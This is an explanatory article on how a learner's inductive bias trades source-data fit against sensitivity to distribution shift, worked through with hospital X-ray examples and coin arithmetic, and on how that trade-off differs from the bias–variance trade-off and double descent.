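# Fitting source data versus resisting distribution shift: how a learner's inductive bias affects its error, and how this differs from the bias–variance trade-off

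## Source data, target data and inductive bias

In machine learning, a learner is a procedure that turns examples into a predictor. People usually use the predictor on cases that differ somewhat from the examples. It can fail on these cases because the learner fitted the examples badly, or because it fitted them well, including regularities that hold only where the examples came from. Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2026), in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, describe a trade-off between these two failures and call it "akin to, but distinct from" the bias–variance trade-off of statistics. The bias–variance trade-off is between models too rigid to fit a pattern and models so flexible that they fit noise.

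For example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two institutions, the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They then tested it on X-rays from a third, the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new patients from the two training institutions and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

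The source is the distribution the training data come from, here the pooled patients of NIH and Mount Sinai. The target is the distribution on which people use the predictor, here Indiana's patients. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. Ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples, does not explain the drop, because both scores were measured on patients who were not in the training data.

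Much of the gap comes from the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of radiographs carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scores 0.861 on the pooled data. The network could use that rule because it could tell from a radiograph which hospital it came from. In a sample of NIH images, about 73% of the patches were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so the pooled score of 0.931 overstated how well it detected pneumonia within either hospital. Its Indiana score was no worse than either of these.

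To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With 5% pneumonia at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on the source and 0.732 on the target, Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the source score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The size of this loss is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals of its two scores overlap. However, all four unbalanced training sets did worse there than the balanced one.

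The training data alone do not determine whether a network learns to recognize the hospital. The network's model class, the set of predictors it can choose from, contains every function it can compute with some setting of its roughly seven million adjustable numbers. A great many of those functions fit the source data about equally well. Some respond to cloudy lung tissue, some to the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, and most to a mixture. Inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer some predictors over others that fit the data equally well, including its choice of model class. Zech and colleagues started from a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, shrank each radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels, and stopped training once the score on a separate tuning set stopped improving. Each of those choices is part of the inductive bias. The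 researchers suspect that shrinking the images, which can erase fine lung findings, makes a network rely more on irrelevant cues.

Tissue images show a similar tendency. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, report that classifiers still often get worse when they are moved between hospitals. Part of the reason may be the large pretrained networks they are built on, which convert an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found that in nine of ten such networks, an image's 50 nearest neighbours shared its medical centre more often than its cancer type. Further training can weaken this tendency. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness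 and downstream performance* (2026) reports better cross-centre robustness for every network tested.

### Three kinds of shift

X is the input (the radiograph) and Y is the label (pneumonia or not). Their joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y), and each kind of shift changes a different factor.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than its wards, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. Swapping the scanners would change every pixel but not the correct diagnosis. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, a spam filter that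 has learned from office mail and then has to sort personal mail. Covariate shift need not increase error equally for all inputs. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes models that were developed on four hospitals and tested on a fifth, and made larger errors as patients became less like the development patients. At one hospital, the error rose slowly and then jumped for the most dissimilar tenth of patients.

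Under label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, pneumonia might be more common at one hospital than at another. Suppose a certain shadow on the lung is four times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. At a hospital where 34.2% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the shadow a 68% chance of having it. At a hospital where 1% have it, the chance is 4%. A predictor that has learned the first figure will greatly overestimate the chance of pneumonia in such patients at the second hospital.

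Under concept shift, the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), changes because the same input is now labelled differently. (Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too, as the shadow example shows, but only through the class frequencies.) The labelling software at Mount Sinai marked a radiograph positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, a looser rule than at NIH or Indiana, so the same image could get opposite labels at different hospitals. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) analyses another cause, in which hospital staff change which measurements they record and when. This changes both the recorded inputs and their relation to the outcome, even though the patients are the same.

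Real moves between hospitals mix all three kinds of shift, and the model's scores sometimes help to separate them. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network at NIH and used it at Stanford with its decision thresholds unchanged. The share of lung edema cases it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. Edema was much more common in the Stanford sample, but label shift alone cannot explain the fall, because it doesn't change how true cases look and so doesn't change the share of them that score above a fixed threshold. The images or the labelling must have changed as well. The average AUC across findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. In Hanoi, where five radiologists had agreed on each label, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, so a target can be easier than the source.

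Commercial products have the same problem. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, trained its first sepsis model on data from a few hospitals and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found a pooled AUC of 0.65 across 11 outside sites. One possible cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and their link with sepsis depends on local prescribing habits. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that the second version had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four US health systems and beat the first at each. Epic had by then switched to a richer model class, and each site had tuned the model on its own past patients, so the gain can't be attributed to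 any one change.

### Epistemic error and total variation distance

Some errors remain no matter how much a learner learns. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 still can't reliably predict each toss. This irreducible uncertainty is called aleatoric. Uncertainty about the coin's probability is epistemic, and more tosses reduce it. Which uncertainty is irreducible depends on the learner's inputs. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from both the radiograph and the patient's symptoms, so two patients with indistinguishable images can have different diagnoses. A network that receives only images can't learn to predict this variation, but it can learn to predict some of it if it also receives the patient's history.

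Sloman and colleagues define epistemic error as the distance between the learner's predictive distribution and the true target distribution, and they measure it by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Strictly, the distance is a supremum, because in some cases no single event attains the largest difference. Take two coins with heads probabilities p and q. A toss has four events: neither side, heads, tails, and either side. The coins' probabilities for these events differ by 0, |p − q|, |(1 − p) − (1 − q)| and 0. The third difference simplifies to |p − q|, so the distance is |p − q|. If a coin's heads probability is 0.7, a learner that forecasts 0.5 has an epistemic error of 0.2. A learner that forecasts 0.7 has no epistemic error, but it still cannot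 predict the next toss with certainty.

The distance runs from 0 to 1. If losses also lie between 0 and 1, a predictor's expected loss can differ between P and Q by at most d(P, Q). The actual difference can be much smaller, because total variation distance counts every detectable difference between the distributions, including those that don't affect a given predictor. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH radiographs and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. It therefore labels an image "NIH" with probability near 1 at one hospital and near 0 at the other, which means the distance between the two image distributions is at least 0.999. Yet the AUC of a pneumonia network trained only on NIH data fell just from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai.

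The measured size of a shift also depends on which distributions one compares. Under covariate shift, the distance between the two distributions of image–label pairs equals the distance between the two distributions of images, which may be close to 1. Sloman and colleagues instead compare the distributions of labels given the image, which covariate shift leaves unchanged, so they measure its extent as zero.

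### What a bound promises

A generalisation bound is a guarantee that, with high probability over the draw of the training sample, a predictor's error on new data exceeds its training error by at most some margin. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, restates a classic one for yes-or-no predictions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h in the model class satisfies

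er(h) ≤ êr(h) + √[(32/m) (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ))]

Here er(h) is the expected error, êr(h) is the error on m training examples, and d now stands for the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. With d = 10, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.47. No error rate can exceed 1, so the guarantee holds but rules out no error rate. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 408,000 examples.

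The inequality is loose because it has to hold for any distribution and for all predictors in the class at once, and most actual cases are much milder than the worst one. Sloman and colleagues' bound, which limits epistemic error instead of total error, is also loose. In many cases in a test on a classic data set of iris measurements, the error exceeded the margin far less frequently than the bound allowed. A loose bound is a poor guide to choosing between learners, because a change to the learner can lower the bound while raising the error. The classic bound also assumes that training data and new data come from the same distribution, so it offers no guarantee about Indiana.

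### Baxter's account of inductive bias

In the inequality above, a larger class widens the margin, but a smaller class may contain no predictor that fits. In a 2000 journal paper, Baxter describes the central problem of inductive bias as choosing a class large enough to contain a good solution and small enough that a learner can find it from few examples. The ideal class would contain only the best predictor, but finding that class is the same as solving the original problem.

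Baxter's way out is to learn the class from related tasks. Telling the letter A from all other characters is one task, telling B from the rest is another, and an "environment" is a probability distribution Q over such tasks. The learner gets a family of model classes and examples from several tasks, and looks for a class H with a low value of

er_Q(H) = the average, over tasks P drawn from Q, of the smallest error on P that any h in H achieves

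The best predictor may differ from task to task, as long as H contains a good one for most of them. Baxter proves that a class that does well on enough training tasks, with enough examples of each, will probably do well on new tasks from the same environment. Some new tasks may still have no good predictor in H, but if er_Q(H) is 0.02, the smallest error achievable in H is 0.2 or more on at most one new task in ten. The number of examples that a new task requires grows with the logarithm of the class's capacity, which is roughly a count of its effectively different predictors, so a small class needs fewer examples.

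Baxter's model makes two simplifications that don't hold in the X-ray case. First, it equates bias with the choice of class and ignores how the learner uses that class. Baxter gives early stopping as an example of what this leaves out. The omission is serious for a large neural network, because the same class contains both a predictor that relies on the lungs and one that relies on hospital markers. Second, the model gives the learner labelled examples of each new task, whereas the pneumonia network got none from Indiana. Its class very probably contained a better predictor for Indiana's patients, but training on the source data did not select it.

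A stronger inductive bias might have kept the learner from using the hospital shortcut, though its source score would have been lower. It might just as easily have ruled out a pattern that helps on both the source and target data. When does fitting the source data better help on the target data, and when does it hurt?

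## Splitting epistemic error into source fit and sensitivity to shift

Sloman and colleagues split the learner's distance from the target into parts with different causes. In their framework, a task is a single distribution that produces data, such as the patients of one hospital or the tosses of one coin. Tasks are drawn from a task distribution, which is much like the environment in Baxter's model. For example, a factory might make two kinds of coin in equal numbers, with heads probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. Picking a coin at random draws a task, and tossing that coin draws data from the task.

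The learner trains on data from source tasks, drawn from a source task distribution, and is then applied to one target task, drawn from a target task distribution. Suppose the target coin comes from another factory, where half of the coins have a heads probability of 0.5 and half have 0.7. Both factories make the 0.7 coin, but their task distributions differ, so this is distribution shift.

Each task distribution has an average, which the paper calls its barycenter. It gives every event the mean of the probabilities that the individual tasks give it:

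average(x) = E[Q(x)], where the task Q comes from the task distribution

The average source distribution, S, gives heads a probability of (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8, and the average target distribution, T, gives it 0.6. S describes a data point whose task is unknown. Someone who picks a new coin from the source factory before every toss will see heads about 80% of the time, although no coin there has a heads probability of 0.8.

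A real target coin has a heads probability of 0.5 or 0.7, never 0.6, so even a learner that predicts T perfectly has an epistemic error of 0.1. The full theorem allows for this with an extra margin and a limit on the probability of exceeding it. The learner's choices affect only the rest of the bound, which concerns the distance from its predictor, P̂, to T.

### The four terms

The learner picks P̂ from its model class. Let P* be the best source approximation, the member of the class closest to S in total variation distance d. The framework uses four quantities:

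- the source-fit term, B = d(P*, S)
- the convergence gap, C = d(P̂, P*)
- the extent of shift, D = d(S, T)
- the learner's shift term, D_learner = d(P*, T) − B

B, which the paper calls approximation bias, depends only on the class and the source. If the class contains only coins with heads probabilities up to 0.7, B is 0.1 regardless of the number of tosses. C, the paper's "lack of convergence", depends on how the learner used its data. After ten tosses with five heads, a learner that copies the observed frequency predicts 0.5, while P* is 0.7, so C is 0.2. D is a property of the environment and is the same for every learner.

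D_learner is how much further P* is from the target than from the source. Sloman and colleagues motivate it with a confounder, a variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome. If the confounder changes, a learner that models its effect will make much larger errors, while a learner that leaves it out will be little affected. D is the same for both learners, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

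The paper gives the example of a network that predicts healthcare outcomes at one location. Its developers can train it on plentiful data from other, somewhat different locations, which lowers C but raises D, or on scarce local data, which does the opposite. They can also choose between a deep network, which may lower B by fitting the training data more closely, and a shallower one, which lowers C because it needs less data. The trade-off between B and D_learner is separate from both choices, and it would remain even if the developers had already chosen their data source and had unlimited data from it.

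The paper attributes C to scarce data, but more data does not always remove it. Many learners use maximum likelihood, which picks the member of the class that makes the observed data most probable. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) explains that if the class does not contain the true distribution, then under certain conditions the estimate converges to the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average, over outcomes from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's. It is infinite if the model gives probability zero to an outcome that can happen, however rarely, even when the total variation distance is tiny.

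For example, suppose a thick coin lands heads with probability 0.5, tails with probability 0.49 and on its edge with probability 0.01. The class contains a "no-edge" model, which gives heads and tails 0.5 each, and a "uniform" model, which gives each of the three outcomes 1/3. The no-edge model is at distance 0.01 from the source and the uniform model at about 0.32, so P* is the no-edge model and B is 0.01. But after the coin lands on its edge once, the no-edge model gives the data probability zero, and maximum likelihood picks the uniform model. C is then 1/3, and further tosses will not reduce it. Finding P* requires a method other than maximum likelihood. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019) studies this problem: given samples from an unknown distribution, choose the candidate closest to it in total variation.

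### Deriving the bound

The derivation needs only the triangle inequality, which lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh list among the basic properties of total variation distance:

d(P, R) ≤ d(P, Q) + d(Q, R)

It follows from the definition. For any event A, |P(A) − R(A)| is at most |P(A) − Q(A)| + |Q(A) − R(A)|, because the same inequality holds for any three numbers. Those two differences are at most d(P, Q) and d(Q, R), so the probabilities of A under P and R differ by at most d(P, Q) + d(Q, R).

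Going from P̂ to T by way of P* gives

d(P̂, T) ≤ d(P̂, P*) + d(P*, T)

The distance from P̂ to P* is C. The definition of D_learner rearranges to d(P*, T) = B + D_learner. Therefore

d(P̂, T) ≤ B + C + D_learner

Going from P* to T by way of S gives d(P*, T) ≤ B + D. Since d(P*, T) is also B + D_learner, D_learner can't be larger than D, and

d(P̂, T) ≤ B + C + D_learner ≤ B + C + D

The looser version of the bound, with D, is a poor guide to choosing a model class. D is the same for every class, so if C is negligible, only lowering B lowers the bound, and the richest class always looks best. The trade-off appears only when D_learner replaces D, because D_learner depends on the class.

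The triangle inequality also limits how far D_learner can fall. Going from S to T by way of P* gives D ≤ B + (B + D_learner), or

D_learner ≥ D − 2B

So a class can make the learner's shift term, D_learner, smaller than D only by fitting the source imperfectly, because if B is zero, P* equals S and D_learner equals D. For D_learner to be zero, B must be at least D/2.

Going from P* to S by way of T gives B ≤ (B + D_learner) + D, or D_learner ≥ −D. Together with the upper limit, this puts D_learner between −D and D, so it is zero when there is no shift. It is also zero under pure covariate shift, because D, as Sloman and colleagues measure it, is zero there. Any error must then come from B, C or the variation between target tasks.

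### Why B cancels

B appears in the tighter bound twice, once on its own and once, with a minus sign, inside D_learner:

B + D_learner = B + d(P*, T) − B = d(P*, T)

The sum is the distance between the target and P*, the best approximation to the source within the class. The source affects this distance only by determining which member of the class is P*. For a given P*, how well it fits the source makes no difference.

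If a predictor fits the source data (small B) and is unaffected by the shift (small D_learner), P* is close to the target. Sloman and colleagues conclude from their bound that a predictor must meet both conditions to reduce epistemic error. This is too strong, because by the identity, a large B does no harm if D_learner is negative by nearly the same amount. Sloman and colleagues themselves note that D_learner can be negative, in which case P* is closer to the target than to the source.

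For example, the source factory's average coin has a heads probability of 0.8 and the target factory's has 0.6, so D is 0.2. Suppose the class contains every coin with a heads probability of at most c. If c is at most 0.8, P* is the coin with heads probability c, B is 0.8 − c, and the distance to the target is |c − 0.6|. The table also includes a second target with a heads probability of 0.9, where D is 0.1.

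| c | B | D_learner (target 0.6) | B + D_learner (target 0.6) | D_learner (target 0.9) | B + D_learner (target 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the target at 0.6, the class that fits the source perfectly (c = 0.8) is 0.2 from the target. Lowering c to 0.7 raises B by 0.1 and lowers D_learner by 0.2, so the distance to the target halves. At c = 0.6 the learner predicts the target exactly, even though B is 0.2. Lowering c further moves the prediction past the target, and the error grows again because B keeps rising while D_learner stays at −0.2, its lowest possible value. At c = 0.4 the restricted learner is no better than the one that fits the source perfectly, and at lower c it is worse.

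The looser sum, B + D, falls from 0.6 to 0.4, 0.3 and then 0.2 as c rises. Someone who relied on it would choose c = 0.8, even though other classes are better.

With the target at 0.9, there is no trade-off. The target is on the far side of the source, so every restriction that moves P* away from the source also moves it away from the target by the same amount. D_learner stays at 0.1, so the error falls as B falls. A richer class never increases the error, and raising c above 0.8 leaves it unchanged because P* stays at 0.8.

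If a class contains S, P* is at distance D from the target T. Restricting the class helps only if the new P* is closer to T than S is, so D_learner must fall by more than B rises. Because D_learner ≥ D − 2B, it can fall by at most twice the rise in B. Moving from c = 0.8 to c = 0.7 reaches that limit when the target is 0.6, but doesn't reduce D_learner when the target is 0.9. The trade-off therefore exists only when the restriction moves P* towards the target.

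If two classes have the same D_learner, the one with the smaller B still does better, because its P* is closer to the target. For example, with the target at 0.6, D_learner is −0.2 in the rows for both c = 0.4 and c = 0.6, so the class with the smaller B does better. Likewise, if two classes have the same B, the one with the smaller D_learner does better. But a modeller can't adjust one term and leave the other alone, because both depend on the same P*, so the sum of the two has to be small.

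### A confounder in numbers

The same arithmetic applies to the confounder. Suppose half of the source radiographs carry a metal marker, and pneumonia is present in 50% of patients with the marker and 10% of those without it. At the target hospital, half of the radiographs also carry the marker, but the marker is unrelated to pneumonia, which 30% of patients in each group have.

Each data point is now a pair, marker and diagnosis. Because the marker is equally common at both hospitals, the distance between the two distributions is the average difference in pneumonia rates across the two groups. The rates differ by 20 percentage points in each group, so D is 0.2. Suppose two classes both have the correct frequency for the marker. A class that can use the marker to predict pneumonia contains the source distribution, so its B is 0 and its D_learner is 0.2. A class that ignores the marker has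 to predict the same rate for both groups. If it predicts 30% for everyone, its distance is 0.2 from the source and 0 from the target, so its B of 0.2 and D_learner of −0.2 add up to 0.

Whether leaving out the marker helps depends on how the target differs from the source. Suppose the marker were more strongly linked to the disease at the target than at the source, with pneumonia rates of 60% and 0% in the two groups. The class that uses the marker would be 0.1 from this target, and the 30% prediction would be 0.3 from it. If the overall rate stays at 30%, leaving out the marker helps only when the gap between the groups' rates falls below 20 percentage points, half the source's gap, or reverses. It hurts when the gap stays above 20 points.

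The example also shows that more than one prediction can meet the definition of P*. Any single rate from 10% to 50% is 0.2 from the source, because moving the rate toward one group's moves it away from the other's by the same amount, so all of these predictions qualify. B is the same for all of them, but D_learner depends on which one is chosen as P*. With the original target (30% in both groups), D_learner is −0.2 if P* is the 30% prediction and 0 if it is the 10% prediction.

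The bound holds for either choice of P*, but its value changes even though the learner and its prediction stay the same. A maximum likelihood learner with plenty of data would predict the overall rate, 30%, which is exactly right for the original target. If P* is also the 30% prediction, C and the bound on the distance to the target are both 0. If P* is the 10% prediction, B and C are both 0.2, D_learner is 0, and the bound is 0.4.

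### Choosing a restriction without knowing the target

In these examples, whoever picks the best class already knows the target. Suppose instead that the target coin's heads probability is 0.6 with probability q and 0.9 otherwise. For c between 0.6 and 0.8, the expected distance from P* to the target is

q(c − 0.6) + (1 − q)(0.9 − c)

The expected distance is smallest at c = 0.6 if q is above one half, and at c = 0.8 if q is below one half. If q is exactly one half, the expected distance is 0.15 for every c in that range, so restricting the class gains nothing on average. A cautious modeller might care more about the worst-case distance, which is 0.2 at c = 0.8 and 0.3 at c = 0.6. At c = 0.75, the distance is 0.15 for either target. A mild restriction can therefore reduce the worst-case distance, but choosing how mild to make it still takes some knowledge of where the target might be.

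Sloman and colleagues, citing Baxter, say that an appropriate inductive bias, such as a less complex class, can make a learner more robust to shift. Whether a less complex class is appropriate depends on the problem. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) studies an idealised learner that chooses the model with the smallest total description length, which is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. A complex model takes more bits to describe but saves bits on each example if it predicts the data better. If a robust model takes 200 more bits to describe than a shortcut and saves 0.1 bits on each example, the learner will use the shortcut until it has 2,000 examples and the robust model after that.

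In that case, a restriction to simple models would keep the learner on the shortcut permanently. The paper also covers the opposite case, in which the robust model is simpler but predicts the source less well than a model that fails under shift. The same restriction would then help the learner under shift, while more source data could lead an unrestricted learner away from the robust model.

Methods that train directly for robustness also require a choice of strength. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses two of them. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within some radius r of the training data. Robust satisficing sets an acceptable loss, τ, and limits how quickly the loss can rise above it as the data change. In the paper's bounds, stronger robustness makes the predictor less sensitive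 to shift but also has a drawback, as a heavier restriction does for the coins. According to the paper, earlier bounds for distributionally robust optimisation only get worse as r grows, so they don't show the benefit. The sum B + C + D has the same defect, since it includes the worse source fit that a restriction causes but not any reduction in sensitivity.

### Inductive bias that the model class does not include

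D_learner depends on the learner only through its model class. Like Baxter's model, it leaves out the parts of inductive bias that affect how a learner searches that class, such as early stopping. For example, suppose a learner can choose any coin, starts with a forecast of 0.5 and moves in small steps towards the observed frequency of heads, which is about 0.8. If its developers stop it at 0.6, its forecast matches the target exactly.

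The class of the learner that stopped early contains the source coin, so B is 0 and D_learner is 0.2. The learner's forecast is 0.2 from P*, so C is also 0.2, and the bound on the forecast's distance from the target is 0.4. A learner restricted to c = 0.6 and trained to the end makes the same forecast, but its bound is 0. The framework counts the useful part of the first learner's inductive bias as a failure to converge, because C measures only how far P̂ is from P*, not whether that gap brings P̂ closer to the target.

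This is a serious limitation for large neural networks. If a class is rich enough to come very close to the source distribution, B is near zero and D_learner is near D, whatever the training method. Two networks with the same architecture have the same model class, and therefore the same B and D_learner, even if one has learned to recognise cloudy lung tissue and the other the hospital. In this framework, any difference between them must appear in C.

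## How this differs from the bias–variance trade-off

In some of the coin examples, a restricted learner beat an unrestricted one because the target differed from the source. Restrictions can also help when nothing shifts, because they keep a learner from fitting chance patterns in its training sample. The bias–variance trade-off is about this problem. It rests on an identity that *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) brought into machine learning from statistics.

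### The decomposition of squared error

For a fixed input, such as a particular radiograph, let y be the outcome of a new case with that input, m the average outcome of all such cases, and f the learner's prediction. The prediction depends on which training sample the learner gets, so f is random too. E is the average over new cases and over all training samples of a given size from the same distribution.

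The error y − f is the sum of y − m and m − f. Squaring and averaging gives

E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − m)²] + E[(m − f)²] + 2E[(y − m)(m − f)]

The last term is zero, because the new case is independent of the training sample and y − m averages to zero. Now let f̄ be the average prediction over all training samples. The distance between f and m splits around it in the same way:

E[(f − m)²] = (f̄ − m)² + E[(f − f̄)²] + 2(f̄ − m)E[f − f̄]

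Again the last term is zero, because f − f̄ averages to zero. Together the two steps give

E[(y − f)²] = E[(y − m)²] + (f̄ − m)² + E[(f − f̄)²]

or, in words, expected squared error = noise + squared bias + variance.

Noise is the aleatoric part of the error, which no predictor can remove. Bias is the other error that would remain after averaging the predictions of many learners, each trained on its own sample. Variance measures how much those learners' predictions differ.

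Geman and colleagues illustrate the extremes with 100 noisy measurements of a curve, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A learner that connects the measured points has no bias at those points, but its variance there is 0.04, equal to the noise variance. A learner that ignores the data and always draws the same curve has no variance, but its bias is the gap between that curve and the true one. Smoothing the data falls between these extremes, averaging out some of the noise but also blurring real peaks and valleys.

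A coin makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8, and a learner sees n tosses and forecasts

w × (observed frequency of heads) + (1 − w) × 0.5

where w is between 0 and 1. With w = 1 the learner copies the frequency. A lower w pulls the forecast towards a fair coin, which statisticians call shrinkage. The average forecast is 0.5 + 0.3w, so the bias is −0.3(1 − w). The observed frequency has variance 0.8 × 0.2/n, or 0.16/n, so the forecast has variance 0.16w²/n. Leaving out the noise, the expected squared error is

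0.09(1 − w)² + 0.16w²/n

Raising w lowers the squared bias and raises the variance. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

w = 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16/n)

The best w is 0.849 for 10 tosses and 0.983 for 100, and it approaches 1 as n grows. Shrinking also helps less with more tosses. The best w lowers the error by 15% with 10 tosses, from 0.0160 to 0.0136, but by less than 2% with 100.

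### When richer models do not trade bias for variance

The bias–variance decomposition is an algebraic identity, so it holds for every learner, but the claim that richer models have less bias and more variance is empirical and can be false.

Geman and colleagues claimed in 1992 that a neural network's bias falls and its variance rises as it gains hidden units (the network's internal computing elements). Their own experiments did not show this pattern, as *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) points out, so the claim was already doubtful at the time. Geman and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to incomplete training and kept the claim. When *A Modern Take* repeated the measurements with modern networks, it found that bias and variance can both fall as a network gets wider.

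The best-known counterexample is double descent, which Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named and documented in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They trained models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model was a weighted sum of N random wave-shaped functions, and training adjusted only the weights. For small N, the error on new images first fell and then rose, as in the textbook account. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the classifier was useless. This is the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough weights to fit every training image exactly. Beyond it, the error fell again, eventually below that of the best small model. A two-layer neural network trained on 4,000 digits gave a similar curve, with the threshold at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

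Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent by inductive bias. Past the threshold, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and the learner selects the one with the smallest weights. A larger class contains more perfect fits, so the selected fit has smaller weights and tends to be smoother. In a demonstration with ten data points, the weight norm (a measure of the weights' overall size) was about 695 for the fit from 40 random functions and about 159 for the fit from 4,000. At the threshold, there are almost no alternative fits, and the available one is jagged.

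One model lets us calculate both parts. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the formula for linear regression with p parameters and n examples, where the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable and the learner takes the smallest weights that fit best. Let γ be p/n, r² the strength of the signal and σ² the variance of the noise. As p and n grow with γ fixed, the expected squared error beyond the noise approaches

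σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1

The terms with σ² are variance, and the term with r² is squared bias. With r² = σ² = 1 the values are:

| Parameters per example (γ) | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.09 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.05 |

Past the threshold, adding parameters raises the bias and lowers the variance, the reverse of the textbook pattern. The bias appears because n examples can determine at most n directions of the signal, and the smallest-weights rule sets the rest to zero. These figures hold the training inputs fixed and average over the noise in the labels. Averaging over the inputs too would count some of the bias as variance, but in this example the variance would still fall and the bias would still rise. The two columns add up to the error in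 every row, so the identity still holds.

None of the overparameterised models in the table does better than a learner that always predicts zero, which has an error of r², here 1. Double descent therefore does not imply that bigger models are better. However, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the smallest-weights fit can predict almost optimally on other data, despite fitting all the noise, if the correlations between the inputs satisfy certain conditions.

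Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent seldom appears in real applications. Researchers see it when they measure complexity by counting parameters, which may be a poor measure for neural networks, and no longer expect it once training includes suitable regularisation, such as early stopping. Studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show it. Belkin and colleagues had noted that a network might need a billion parameters to reach the threshold on ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes. Many image networks of the time had fewer, so the old U-shaped curve was a better guide to their error.

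Theorists are still working on why large networks generalise. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, divide the possible changes to a network's training outputs into directions in which training reduces the loss and directions in which it doesn't. Noise in the second group can't affect predictions on new inputs. Test error under squared loss consists of bias plus the variance from noise in the first group. Double descent is noise moving between the groups as the network grows past the threshold. They assume new cases are interchangeable with training cases, so their analysis explains generalisation within the source but not transfer to a target.

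Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*, report that in ensembles of deep classifiers, squared bias roughly equals variance on each correctly classified example, so examples with higher bias also have higher variance. This pattern can coexist with the trade-off, which compares models rather than examples.

So the number of parameters alone does not determine a learner's position on either trade-off. A large model can be useless or accurate depending on whether the learner prefers small weights. Like early stopping, this preference is a part of inductive bias that B and D_learner do not include.

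### Comparing the two splits

Squared bias, variance and noise add up exactly to the expected error. B + C + D_learner is only an upper bound on the distance to the average target, and it can be much larger than that distance. For example, the learner that stopped early at exactly the right forecast still had a bound of 0.4.

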